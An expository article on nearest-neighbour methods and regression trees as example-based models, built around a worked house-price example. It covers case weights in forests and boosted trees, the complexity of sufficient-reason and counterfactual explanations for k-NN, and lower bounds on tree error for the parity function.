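# Nearest neighbours and regression-tree leaves as example-based models: what they explain and what limits them

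## How nearest neighbours and regression trees predict from past cases

The k-nearest-neighbour method (k-NN) and the regression tree are two standard ways to predict a number, such as the price of a house, from past cases. Each past case, called a training case, consists of some features (floor area, age, district) and a known outcome (the sale price). For a new house, k-NN finds the k most similar training cases and averages their outcomes. A regression tree uses a series of yes/no questions to assign the new house to a group of training cases, and averages the outcomes in that group. Both methods interest people who study how to explain predictions, because every prediction is based on particular past cases that anyone with access to the records can look up.

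Suppose we want to predict the price of a house of 84 square metres from six past sales, using floor area as the only feature. Houses of 50, 60 and 70 square metres sold for 100, 120 and 140 thousand. Houses of 100, 110 and 120 square metres sold for 260, 280 and 300 thousand.

### Nearest neighbours

k-NN barely has a training stage. The method just remembers the data, as MIT's *Non-parametric Models*, a chapter of course notes, explains, and all the work happens when a new case arrives. The user has to supply the number k and a distance, meaning a rule that turns any pair of cases into a number for how far apart they are. With one feature the natural distance is the difference in square metres. With several, the usual choice is the Euclidean distance: square the difference in each feature, add up the squares and take the square root.

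With k set to 3, the prediction for the 84-square-metre house uses the three sales closest to it in size, which are the houses of 70 square metres (14 away), 100 (16 away) and 60 (24 away). Their prices were 140, 260 and 120 thousand, so the predicted price is their average, about 173 thousand. When the outcome is a category instead of a number, the prediction is the most common category among the neighbours.

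The choice of k matters a lot even here. With k = 1 the method copies the price of the 70-square-metre house and predicts 140. With k = 6 it averages every sale on record and predicts 200 for any house. One odd sale can distort the prediction when k is small, while a large k brings in houses that have little in common with the new one. One compromise is to give closer neighbours more weight. *Instance-Based Learning*, a textbook chapter by Tom Mitchell, describes weighting each neighbour by the inverse square of its distance. This would raise the prediction for the 84-square-metre house from 173 to about 180, because the 60-square-metre house would lose most of its weight.

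The nearest-neighbour method goes back to *Discriminatory Analysis* (Fix and Hodges, 1951), a report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine on deciding which of two populations an observation came from. The usual method assumed that both populations were normally distributed, and Fix and Hodges feared very bad results where that assumption failed. They proposed instead to count how many sample points from each population lay near the new observation. A small neighbourhood of fixed size might hold hardly any points, and a large one would no longer describe the spot in question, so they suggested choosing a number k and expanding the neighbourhood until it held k points. They proved that as the samples grow, with k also growing but more slowly, the error rates approach those of a procedure based on exact knowledge of both populations. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that,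 given unlimited data, classifying by the single nearest neighbour (k = 1) produces errors at most twice as often as the best possible rule. Both results concern the limit of unlimited data, and Fix and Hodges left the method's behaviour on moderate samples to later experiments.

### Regression trees

Each question in a regression tree normally compares one feature with a threshold, as in "Is the floor area below 85 square metres?" The final groups are called leaves. According to Christoph Molnar's *Decision trees*, the prediction for a new case is the average outcome of the training data in the leaf it reaches.

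The algorithm finds the questions by search. It first calculates a group's squared error, which measures how widely the outcomes scatter, by subtracting the group's average from each outcome, squaring the differences and adding them up. The six houses have an average price of 200 thousand and a squared error of 40,000. The algorithm then tries every possible cut that divides the group in two and, for each cut, adds up the squared errors of the two sides.

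| Cut between (m²) | Average price below | Average price above | Squared error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 60 | 100 | 220 | 28,000 |
| 60 and 70 | 110 | 245 | 15,700 |
| 70 and 100 | 120 | 280 | 1,600 |
| 100 and 110 | 155 | 290 | 15,700 |
| 110 and 120 | 180 | 300 | 28,000 |

The cut between 70 and 100 removes 96% of the error, far more than any other cut. The tree sets the threshold halfway, at 85, so the 84-square-metre house falls in the leaf with the three small houses and the tree predicts 120 thousand.

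With more data, the algorithm would repeat the search inside each group, over every feature, until some stopping rule applied. The six-house tree stops after one question. If it continued until each leaf held a single house, the new house would fall in the same leaf as the 70-square-metre one, and the prediction would be 140, the same as for k-NN with k = 1. StatLect's *Decision tree* warns that the fewer cases a leaf may hold, the more likely the tree is to overfit, which means to reproduce accidents of the training data. But stopping early can miss good cuts, because a cut that looks useless can make the next one valuable. The common remedy is to grow a large tree and then prune it. The search is greedy, which means it takes the best next cut without looking ahead. The MIT notes explain that this is because finding the best complete set of cuts is NP-complete, so no known method does it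 quickly in general.

Loh (2011), in *Classification and regression trees*, names AID as the first regression tree algorithm. Segal, in *Regression Trees and Random Forests*, recounts that the approach became popular later, with the 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees* by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone. The book's method, CART, uses the same squared-error search as AID.

The tree's prediction of 120 is somewhat suspect, because every threshold between 70 and 100 gives the same error of 1,600 and 85 is only the conventional choice. With a threshold of 80, the same six sales would give a prediction of 280 for the same house. The tree's prediction jumps from 120 to 280 at the threshold. The 3-NN prediction also jumps at 85, where the 110-square-metre house replaces the 60-square-metre one among the neighbours, but only from 173 to 227.

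### One sum for both methods

Both predictions have the same algebraic form. Write y₁ to yₙ for the outcomes of the n training cases. Then

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

where each w is a case weight, the number that multiplies one training case's outcome. In k-NN the weight is 1/k for each neighbour and 0 for everything else. In a tree it is 1 divided by the size of the leaf for each case in the leaf that the new case reaches, and 0 elsewhere. For the 84-square-metre house the weights are as follows.

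| Floor area (m²) | Price (thousand) | Weight in 3-NN | Weight in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 60 | 120 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 70 | 140 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 260 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 110 | 280 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Written this way, the predictions of 173 and 120 thousand differ by only one house. Both methods use the same two houses, but 3-NN adds the one of 100 square metres and the tree adds the one of 50. The gap of 53 thousand is a third of the difference between those two houses' prices. Somebody who knows the district may have a view on which of them is the better comparison.

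The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so the prediction is an average and cannot be higher than the highest number in it or lower than the lowest. For a house of 200 square metres, the three nearest neighbours are the houses of 100, 110 and 120 square metres, which also make up the tree's upper leaf. Both methods therefore predict 280 thousand, which is less than the 120-square-metre house sold for. For a studio of 20 square metres, both predict 120 thousand, which is more than the 50-square-metre house sold for.

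Models built from many trees also fail to extrapolate. freerangestats.info's *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (2016) fitted four kinds of model to an artificial dataset with one feature and one outcome, then used them to predict outside the range of the training data. A plot of the results made the weakness obvious in both tree-based models, a forest (many trees averaged) and boosted trees (many trees added together, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees). Teaching slides from LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning* list poor extrapolation as a disadvantage of trees, along with difficulty modelling smooth functions, which a tree can only approximate in steps.

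One solution is to fit a straight line inside each leaf instead of taking an average. Loh describes an algorithm, M5', that builds an ordinary tree first and then fits these lines. In the upper leaf of the house example, the price rises by 2 thousand per square metre, so the line gives 460 thousand for the 200-square-metre house. This looks more sensible, but no recorded sale is close to that size, and errors from a fitted line tend to grow outside the range of the data, especially if the true relation is not straight.

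The line also changes what the case weights mean. The 460 is still a weighted sum of the same three prices, but the weights are now about −4.2 for the 100-square-metre house, 0.3 for the 110 and 4.8 for the 120. It would be odd to justify the 460 to a buyer by citing a comparable sale with a negative weight. A plain average is easy to explain by its cases partly because it always stays within the range of their prices.

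The cases at least make the problem visible. A prediction of 280 thousand looks like any other on its own, but the list of three comparable houses shows that it is based only on much smaller houses, the largest of them 80 square metres smaller than the one for sale.

### Explaining by cases and explaining by features

An example-based explanation accounts for a prediction by showing similar or influential training cases. A feature-based explanation gives how much each feature contributed to the prediction, or names the features that were enough to produce it. Here are both for the 84-square-metre house.

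| | 3-NN | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 173 thousand | 120 thousand |
| Example-based | Houses of 60, 70 and 100 m² sold for 120, 140 and 260 | Houses of 50, 60 and 70 m² sold for 100, 120 and 140 |
| Feature-based | Floor area lowers the price by 27, from an average of 200 | Floor area lowers the price by 80, from an average of 200; an area below 85 m² suffices for this prediction |

When floor area is the only feature, it accounts for the whole difference. With many features, somebody has to decide how to divide the difference among them. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, covers two popular techniques for this, Shapley values and LIME, which present a prediction as a sum of feature effects. The chapter treats such techniques as a kind of model on top of the original model, and for that reason advises caution about using them for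 high-stakes justification. The list of neighbours needs no additional model. It is faithful, meaning that it reports what the model computed, and anyone can check this by averaging the three prices.

Molnar counts k-NN as explicitly example-based and decision trees as implicitly so, because a tree finds the training cases similar to the new one, meaning those in the same leaf, and returns their average. A tree offers both a feature-based explanation, the path of questions, and an example-based one, the houses in the leaf. In practice, most people read the questions and ignore the houses. k-NN has no equivalent of the path because its distance normally uses every feature for every prediction.

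People can dispute a prediction by pointing to facts about the real cases behind it. The owner of the 84-square-metre house might point out that the 60-square-metre one had a leaking roof, or that the register has a price wrong. The owner can use a house's weight to calculate how much correcting its price would change the prediction. Suppose a clerk typed 140 thousand for the 70-square-metre house when the real price was 240 thousand. That house has a weight of 1/3 in 3-NN, so the correction of 100 thousand raises the prediction by a third of that, from 173 to 207 thousand.

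In the tree the house also has a weight of 1/3, which suggests a rise from 120 to 153. But prices helped to choose the split, and after the correction the best single cut moves from 85 square metres to 65. This groups the new house with the four more expensive ones, and the prediction becomes 270. So the leaf shows accurately how the tree got from its groups to its prediction, but gives very little indication of what happens if a member of the group changes and the tree is refitted. Google's course page *Overfitting and pruning* notes that changing even a few examples can completely alter a tree's structure and interpretation. k-NN doesn't have this problem as long as nobody uses the outcomes to tune the distance.

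Neither list of houses explains why these were the right houses to compare. For k-NN, the unexplained part is the distance measure. *Instance-Based Learning* gives an example where cases have 20 features but only 2 matter. Cases that agree on both may still lie far apart, because the other 18 dominate the distance. Units can also affect the result. If the records included how far each house is from the nearest station, writing that in metres instead of kilometres could change which houses count as near, and the list would look just as authoritative either way. The chapter suggests rescaling each feature to reduce errors on held-out cases. This helps accuracy, but the scales then need explaining too.

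The path of questions in a tree accurately records how that tree sorted a case, but it is weak evidence that those features matter in the world, because the choice of splits can depend on the algorithm. Loh ran several tree algorithms on the same data, 93 car models from 1993, to predict whether a car had front-, rear- or four-wheel drive. With the manufacturer left out, five of the algorithms produced trees with splits, and those trees used thirteen different features between them. The most common feature, passenger capacity, appeared in only three. Loh attributes this partly to differences between the algorithms and partly to the lack of any dominant feature. Exhaustive search also favours features with many distinct values, because they offer more places to split.

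How much a person learns from the cases depends on whether they can understand each one. *Methods Overview* illustrates k-NN with images, where showing the k most similar pictures fully explains the prediction. A viewer can see at once whether those pictures resemble the new one. If each case is a row of several hundred numbers, printing three neighbours' rows next to the new one would help almost nobody. Houses described by a handful of features are easy to compare.

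The number of cases behind a prediction matters too. The user chooses it in k-NN, but the size of a leaf depends on the data and the stopping rule. Loh also fitted trees to the lung capacity of 654 children, each described by age, height, sex and smoking status. Any one child is easy to picture, but the CART tree had six leaves, so a leaf held 109 children on average, far too many to go through one by one. The tree's questions were more useful than its cases here. A larger tree of the same type split almost entirely on height, and Loh could see from its leaf averages that lung capacity rises steadily as children get taller.

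## Exact results on which cases and features account for a prediction

A single tree's prediction comes from one leaf, so anyone can list the training cases behind it. The prediction of a forest, or of boosted trees that minimise squared error, is also an exact weighted sum of training outcomes, even though these models combine hundreds of trees and people often treat them as black boxes. Feature-based explanations have exact definitions too, but some are hard to compute even for k-NN.

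### Case weights in a forest

A forest averages the predictions of its trees, and each tree averages the outcomes in one leaf. The weight of a training case in the forest is therefore the average of its weights in the individual trees. With T trees,

wᵢ = (wᵢ in tree 1 + wᵢ in tree 2 + … + wᵢ in tree T) / T

where the weight in each tree is, as before, 1 divided by the size of the leaf, or 0 outside it. Standard random forests train each tree on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement, so some cases appear twice or more and others not at all. A case that appears twice in a leaf counts twice.

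A forest for the six house sales could have three trees. The first is the tree from the previous section, with its threshold at 85 square metres. The second comes from a resample that lacks the 70-square-metre house and has the 60-square-metre one twice. Its best cut lies between 60 and 100, so the threshold is 80 and the 84-square-metre house falls in the upper leaf. The third comes from a resample that lacks the 60-square-metre house and has the 70-square-metre one twice, so its threshold is 85 again.

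| Floor area (m²) | Price (thousand) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 60 | 120 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 70 | 140 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 3/9 |
| 100 | 260 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 110 | 280 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 120 | 300 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Prediction | | 120 | 280 | 127 | 176 |

The forest's weights are still never negative and add up to 1, so its prediction must lie within the range of the recorded prices. The forest predicts 176 thousand, close to the 173 thousand that 3-NN predicts.

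In *Why do Random Forests Work?*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) describe trees and forests as adaptive nearest-neighbour methods, an idea they credit to Lin and Jeon (2006). In a tree, two cases are close if they share a leaf. In a forest, they are closer the more often they share a leaf, and sharing a small leaf counts for more. The method is adaptive because the training outcomes help to determine which cases are close. A feature unrelated to price affects the distance in ordinary k-NN as much as any other feature, but in a forest it produces few useful cuts, so it has less effect on which houses become neighbours. The drawback is that the neighbours depend on the training outcomes and on random resampling.

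Some weights in a large forest are tiny, so counting every case with a weight above zero can exaggerate how many really matter. Curth and colleagues use a measure that works out, for one prediction, as

effective number of neighbours = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

For k-NN this gives exactly k, because k squared weights of 1/k² add up to 1/k. For the three-tree forest it gives 81/17, or about 4.8, although all six houses carry some weight. (For a whole set of new cases, the sums of squares are averaged first.)

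In a simulation with 500 training cases and five features, Curth and colleagues grew trees without resampling until each leaf held one training case. One such tree works like 1-NN with a learned distance. When a forest of these trees predicted the outcome of a training case, every tree returned that case's outcome, so the effective number of neighbours was 1. The number was higher for new cases, because different trees matched a new case with different training cases. This number rose as they added trees and as they made the choice of cuts more random. Adding trees never increased the error on new cases. More randomness reduced the error up to a point and then increased it, as raising k does in k-NN.

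### Case weights in boosted trees

Boosting with squared error starts by predicting the average training outcome for every case. The algorithm calculates the residuals, which are the actual outcomes minus the current predictions, and fits a tree to them. It multiplies the tree's leaf averages by a number called the learning rate, adds them to the predictions, and repeats with the new residuals.

Geertsema and Lu (2026), in *AXIL*, prove that every prediction of the finished model is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The starting prediction is one, with a weight of 1/n for each case. If all the current predictions are weighted sums of outcomes, so are the residuals, because each is an outcome minus such a sum. Averaging residuals within a leaf and adding the result to a prediction gives another weighted sum. The property therefore survives every tree. In matrix form,

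Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ + λWₜ(I − Kₜ₋₁)

where each row of Kₜ holds the weights for one prediction after t trees, λ is the learning rate, Wₜ is the operation of averaging within the leaves of tree t, and I is the identity matrix.

An example with two small trees shows what can happen to the weights. Suppose there are four houses with two features, size and location, and each tree splits once. The first tree splits by size, which removes the most error, and the second splits by location. The learning rate is 1, so the first tree replaces the starting average of 200 thousand with its leaf averages. Prices are in thousands.

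| House | Size | Location | Price | Prediction after tree 1 | Residual | Prediction after tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | outskirts | 120 | 150 | −30 | 110 |
| B | small | centre | 180 | 150 | +30 | 190 |
| C | large | outskirts | 200 | 250 | −50 | 210 |
| D | large | centre | 300 | 250 | +50 | 290 |

Now write A, B, C and D for the four prices and follow the prediction for house A.

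- Tree 1 groups A with B, so the prediction is (A + B)/2.
- The residual of A is A − (A + B)/2 = (A − B)/2. In the same way, the residual of C is (C − D)/2.
- Tree 2 groups A with C and adds the average of their residuals, which is (A − B + C − D)/4.

The total is ¾A + ¼B + ¼C − ¼D, which is 90 + 45 + 50 − 75 = 110.

So weights can be negative. If house D had sold for 40 thousand more, the prediction for house A would be 10 thousand lower, even though A and D differ in both features and never share a leaf. This happens because the gap between C and D is used to help estimate how much cheaper houses on the outskirts are. A higher price for D widens that gap, which increases the estimated discount for the outskirts and lowers the prediction for A.

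Like the straight line's prediction in the previous section, the prediction of 110 is outside the range of recorded prices, and a list of comparable sales would be just as odd a justification. It makes more sense to say that the first two houses give an average of 150 for small houses, and that houses on the outskirts sold for less than central ones of the same size. The four sales still account for the prediction exactly, but through comparisons between houses.

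Geertsema and Lu work through the same two groupings with a learning rate of ½. The weights for A are then ½, ¼, ¼ and 0. None of these is negative, but in the house example the next two trees would split by size and location again and lower the weight of D to −⅛. With more such trees, D's weight approaches −¼, its value for a learning rate of 1.

The weights for each prediction always add up to 1. If every tree trains on all the cases, each training case's weights also add up to 1 across the predictions for all training cases. An unusual sale therefore has the same total weight as an ordinary one, though its weight may be concentrated on fewer predictions.

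The exact sum requires each step to be linear in the outcomes. Classification trees and forests that predict probabilities meet this requirement, but boosted classifiers trained with the usual logarithmic loss generally do not, because they start from the log-odds, which is not a weighted sum of the outcomes. Geertsema and Lu prove that no such fixed weights exist for a class of neural networks that includes the standard cases.

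Computing the weights for a few predictions is fast, but a complete table for a million training cases would need 8 terabytes of memory. Geertsema and Lu avoid building the table by working backwards through the trees for one prediction at a time. For a model with 100 trees and 10 million training cases, they obtained the weights behind 10 predictions in about two minutes.

### How many cases carry weight

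An exact list of cases is of little use if it has thousands of entries. Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, counted the training cases with a weight above zero in forests of 500 trees. For predicting how readily chemical compounds dissolve in fat as opposed to water, with a dataset of 4,200 compounds, a prediction drew on an average of 137.5 compounds. For recognising handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images, the average was 5,847 images.

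Boström then kept only the heaviest cases for each prediction, rescaled their weights to add up to 1, and measured accuracy again.

| Task | Cases kept | Share of the original weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 1 | 22% | error 0.988 |
| Compounds | 5 | 48% | error 0.822 |
| Compounds | 15 | 64% | error 0.796 |
| Compounds | all (137.5 on average) | 100% | error 0.796 |
| Digits | 1 | 0.8% | 86.1% correct |
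| Digits | 5 | 2.9% | 95.2% correct |
| Digits | 10 | 4.8% | 97.4% correct |
| Digits | 50 | 14% | 98.4% correct |
| Digits | all (5,847 on average) | 100% | 97.2% correct |

The error for the compounds is the root mean squared error, so lower is better. Using fifteen compounds worked as well as using the full list, and using ten digit images worked slightly better than using thousands. The many cases with small weights seem to have made the digit predictions somewhat worse, presumably because an image that shares a leaf with the new one in only a few trees often doesn't look much like it.

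These short lists are faithful only because Boström changed the model to match them. Showing only the ten heaviest images to explain the original forest's prediction would leave out 95% of the weight. The problem is milder for the compounds. If one compound has 22% of the weight, the effective number of neighbours is at most about 20, however long the full list is.

The forest's settings also affect the length of the list. With a smaller set of features for the compounds, going from 100 trees to 1,500 raised the average number of cases from 54 to 323 but reduced the error only from 0.852 to 0.844. Raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 30 increased both the list, from 54 cases to 978, and the error, from 0.849 to 0.992. More training data made the list slightly shorter, from 62 cases with 500 training compounds to 54 with 3,500. When Boström turned the same task into a yes/no classification,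 the list grew to more than 560 cases, because a leaf can stop splitting once all its members have the same answer.

These numbers come from only two datasets, so they are a rough guide at best. Still, they suggest that a forest can have readable case lists without losing much accuracy, at least on some problems.

### What happens when a case is removed

A case's weight does not by itself show how much the prediction depends on that case. The 70-square-metre house has a weight of 1/3 in the original tree. Removing it from the leaf, with nothing else changed, would leave the houses of 50 and 60 square metres and lower the prediction for the 84-square-metre house from 120 to 110 thousand.

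If we delete the house from the records and fit the tree again, the best cut still separates the cheap houses from the expensive ones. But the gap between the two groups now runs from 60 to 100 square metres, so the threshold moves from 85 to 80. The 84-square-metre house then falls in the upper leaf, and its predicted price rises to 280 thousand. The estimate based on the weights got both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

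Removing a neighbour from k-NN also does more than delete one term from the sum, because the next nearest case takes its place. In 3-NN, removing the house of 70 square metres brings in the one of 110, and the prediction rises from 173 to 220 thousand. This change is easy to work out in advance from the order of distances, whereas the only general way to find the effect on a tree is to refit it.

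In Geertsema and Lu's method, a training case's weight is the change in the prediction when that case's outcome rises by one unit and the trees keep their structure. Geertsema and Lu state that the weights do not measure the effect of removing a case and retraining, but they tested how well the weights identify cases whose removal affects the prediction. On 20 regression datasets, they ranked the training cases for each prediction by the absolute value of their weights, removed between 0.1% and 2% of the training cases from the top of the list, retrained the boosted trees, and recorded how far the prediction moved.

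Removing the cases with the largest weights moved predictions roughly two to ten times as far as removing random cases, depending on the dataset. AXIL also had a higher average than each of three other methods for boosted trees on 14 of the 20 datasets, but the margins were often small, and its lead over all three was statistically significant on only 5. So the weights are a good guide to which cases to check first. They don't measure how far the prediction would move without a given case, and averages over many predictions can hide individual jumps like the one from 120 to 280.

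The rival methods measure different things, so it is risky to treat "influence" as a single quantity. When Geertsema and Lu changed training outcomes and held the trees fixed, AXIL's scores had a correlation of 1 with the resulting changes in predictions, by construction. For two of the rivals, the average correlation was about 0.28 (BoostIn) and 0.67 (TREX).

### Sufficient features and counterfactuals

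Feature-based explanations can be exact too. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) study sufficient reasons and counterfactual explanations for k-NN classifiers with two possible answers. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the model's answer, whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual explanation is an input that gets the opposite answer, preferably as close as possible to the original.

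Suppose a lender approves applicants who have proof of identity and either a salary or a guarantor. The model could be 1-NN that stores all eight possible kinds of applicant. An applicant with none of the three is refused. "No proof of identity" is a sufficient reason for the refusal, because nobody without it is approved. "No salary and no guarantor" is another. Both reasons are minimal, meaning that no part of either would be enough, but only the first is a smallest one.

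Neither shows the applicant how to get approved. An applicant who supplied only the missing proof of identity would still be refused for lack of a salary or guarantor. The closest counterfactuals change two answers, giving the applicant proof of identity and either a salary or a guarantor.

With images, a counterfactual can be much easier to understand than a list of features. Barceló and colleagues trained 1-NN on 784-pixel images of the digits 4 and 9. For one image of a 4, the closest counterfactual changed 13 pixels, roughly where a 4 would have to differ to become a 9. With only the nearest neighbour, the viewer would see another 4 and have to guess which of the differences mattered.

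Finding the k nearest neighbours takes one pass over the training data. Finding these feature-based explanations can be far harder, depending on the distance measure. In the table below, "fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means a fast general method would also provide fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between features, and Hamming distance counts the yes/no features on which two cases differ. Barceló and colleagues assume that k is odd.

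| Task | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the closest counterfactual | fast for any fixed k | hard | hard |
| Check that given features suffice, k = 1 | fast | fast | fast |
| Check that given features suffice, k = 3 or more | fast for any fixed k | hard | hard |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | hard | hard | hard |

With Euclidean distance, the points equally far from two training cases form a flat surface. Any region of the input space whose points share the same nearest neighbours therefore has flat sides, and fast algorithms can find the closest point in such a region. The method has to repeat this search for each possible set of neighbours, and the number of sets grows steeply with k. For counterfactuals, Barceló and colleagues prove that this growth is probably unavoidable. With Manhattan distance the surface bends, so the argument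 from flat sides no longer holds.

For 1-NN with Manhattan or Hamming distance, the check is simple enough to do by hand. To test whether "no proof of identity" is enough for a refusal, we copy each approved applicant's other answers to the new applicant in turn, leaving proof of identity at "no". If the model refuses every resulting hybrid, the reason is sufficient. This works because copying brings the hybrid as close as possible to the approved case, and it reduces the distance to any refused case by no more than it reduces the distance to the approved one. The argument does not extend to k = 3, because an approval then needs two approved neighbours, and moving towards one may mean moving away from the other.

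Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard because a classic network problem can be converted into it. That problem is to choose as few points as possible so that every link has at least one chosen end. For k = 1, Barceló and colleagues turn any such network into a k-NN training set with one feature for each point. The new case is all zeros. For each link, they add one case of the opposite class, with ones at the link's two ends and zeros elsewhere, and two cases of the same class as the new case, each with one of those ones removed. A set of features then guarantees the new case's class exactly when the corresponding points touch every link, so a fast way to find the smallest sufficient reason would also solve the network problem quickly.

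These results are about the hardest possible inputs, and real data may be easier. Barceló and colleagues could compute explanations for 1-NN with hundreds of features and up to about a thousand training cases, using standard optimisation software on a laptop. This is useful for small problems, but the MNIST training set is much larger, with 60,000 images.

One can also often settle for a minimal sufficient set, from which no feature can be dropped, instead of the smallest one. Wherever checking sufficiency is fast, one can start with all the features and drop them one by one as long as the rest remain sufficient. The result may not be the smallest set, and a different order of dropping can lead to a different set. Depending on which feature the program tried to drop first, an applicant could get "no proof of identity" or "no salary and no guarantor", and both explanations would be exactly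 true.

A more basic problem with sufficient reasons is that the guarantee must cover every possible combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur, such as a house of 20 square metres with nine bedrooms. A set of features that determines the prediction for every real house may fail the definition because of a few impossible houses, so exact explanations can be longer than anyone needs.

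### Redundant questions on a tree's path

The previous section treated the path of questions as a tree's natural feature-based explanation. The path is always sufficient to determine the prediction, since any case with the same answers reaches the same leaf, but it may contain conditions that make no difference to the prediction.

Suppose a tree applies the lender's rule and tests first for a salary. If there is none, it tests for a guarantor, and if there is one, for proof of identity. An applicant with a guarantor but no salary and no proof of identity follows the path "no salary, has a guarantor, no proof of identity" to a refusal. The lack of proof of identity would have been enough on its own. Worse, the path makes it look as if having a guarantor contributed to the refusal, when it could only have helped the applicant.

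The order of the questions causes the problem. A tree with proof of identity at the top would refuse the same applicant after one question. But the training algorithm picks the question that best separates the training cases, so the question about proof of identity may end up near the bottom if few past applicants lacked it. Barceló and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on this problem by Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*.

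Redundant conditions are easy to remove from a tree's path. A condition is redundant if, once it is dropped, no case that meets the remaining conditions can reach a leaf with a different answer. Checking this takes one pass over the leaves, whereas the corresponding check for 3-NN with Hamming distance is hard in general. Trees therefore have an advantage over k-NN here, but only if someone removes the redundant conditions before showing the path to a user.

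### Feature scores for k-NN

Scores divide the credit for a prediction among the features but, unlike sufficient reasons, guarantee nothing about other inputs. General-purpose methods such as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, can compute scores for any model by repeatedly changing the input and observing the output. This works badly for k-NN classifiers because their output is a vote, and changing one feature often does not affect the vote.

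Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, rewrite the nearest-neighbour vote as a comparison of distances. In 3-NN with two classes, the class whose second-nearest case is closer wins, because it is the first to supply two of the three neighbours. The difference between the squared distances to each class's second-nearest case is a margin. Its sign gives the prediction, and it changes gradually, unlike the vote. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum over features, so the margin can be split by feature.

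When k = 1, the nearest case in each class determines the prediction. For example, a new house has a rescaled floor area of 2 and a rescaled distance from the station of 1. The nearest expensive house has values of 3 and 1, and the nearest cheap house has values of 1 and 3.

| | Floor area | Distance from station | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference from the cheap house | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Squared difference from the expensive house | 1 | 0 | 1 |
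| Contribution to "expensive" | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The model classifies the new house as expensive, and the whole margin comes from its distance from the station. Floor area contributes nothing because the new house is halfway between the other two in size.

Bley and colleagues modify this simple split. They average over several neighbours around the deciding one and shift the point from which they measure each feature's contribution, using settings they chose by experiment. As a result, the scores no longer add up exactly to the margin. The rewritten vote is still exact, but dividing the credit among features involves some judgement. The method takes little computation, about as much as running the classifier twice.

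To test the scores, Bley and colleagues removed features from each input in order of importance, filled the gaps with plausible values, and recorded how soon the model's answer flipped. If the scores are good, the answer should flip early. On 9 of 11 datasets, their method did better than both SHAP and a simpler method that removes one feature at a time. On the chest X-ray dataset, it scored 0.189 and SHAP scored 0.850, on a scale from −1 to 1 where lower is better. SHAP did better on the other two, which concern car ratings and rice varieties.

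Some of the nine wins were tiny. On a raisin dataset the scores were 0.623 and 0.632, a difference well within the margin of error. SHAP also used only ten random orders of removal per input and would probably have improved with more, though the advantage on images looks too large for this to explain all of it. All 11 tests of k-NN used two-class problems, so they don't show how well the approach works for regression, where k-NN averages values such as prices.

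## Proofs that each distinct region needs its own example

An exact explanation of a prediction is of little use if the prediction is wrong. To predict well, k-NN and trees can need an enormous number of training cases when the right answer changes often across the input space. For a few artificial patterns, short proofs give the number.

### Fitting the data and learning the pattern

k-NN and trees can fit very complicated data. With k = 1, k-NN reproduces any training outcomes whatsoever, provided that no two training cases have identical features, because each case is its own nearest neighbour. A tree that splits until every leaf holds one case does the same. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, make this point about kernel machines, a related family of models. Kernel machines can represent any labelling of a training set, but they can efficiently represent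 only a small subset of all functions.

A model's capacity, the range of patterns it can represent, therefore means little until we compare it with the number of training cases. One way to do this is to ask how many regions, parts of the input space where the model gives one constant prediction, it can get right with n training cases.

Bengio, Delalleau and Simard (2010) give a simple argument for trees in *Decision Trees Do Not Generalize to New Variations*. A leaf predicts the average outcome of its training cases, so every leaf needs at least one. A tree with n training cases therefore has at most n leaves, and so at most n regions. If the true pattern takes N constant pieces to reproduce, the tree needs at least N training cases.

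If a street has ten blocks that alternate between cheap and expensive, a tree that uses only the position along the street needs ten leaves, and so at least ten sales. A person with a map would probably notice the alternation after four or five blocks and guess the rest. The tree cannot do this, and it gives a block without sales the same price as a neighbouring block.

### A tree on the parity function

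A model that gets most regions right might be good enough, even if it doesn't reproduce the pattern exactly. We can calculate how much error remains for the parity function, which is determined by whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. For example, 0110 is even and 0111 is odd. Changing any single bit changes the answer. We assume that all 2^d strings of d bits are equally likely and that the recorded answers contain no mistakes.

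Bengio, Delalleau and Simard prove that a tree trained on n different strings has an error rate of at least 1/2 − n/2^(d+1). The quickest way to prove this is to count leaves, as Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2024) do for a more general problem in *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size*.

1. Each question asks about one bit, so a leaf contains all the strings that agree on the bits the tree asked about along the way.
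2. Suppose the tree left at least one bit unasked. Pair each string in the leaf with the one that differs only in that bit. The two strings in a pair have opposite answers, so exactly half the strings in the leaf are even. Whatever the leaf predicts is wrong for half of them.
3. If the tree asked about all d bits, the leaf contains a single string, and the prediction can be right.
4. A leaf with s strings is therefore right about at most (s + 1)/2 of them. Adding this up over L leaves, the tree is right about at most (2^d + L)/2 strings.
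5. The tree has at most n leaves, so it is right about at most (2^d + n)/2 of the 2^d strings. The error rate is therefore at least 1/2 − n/2^(d+1).

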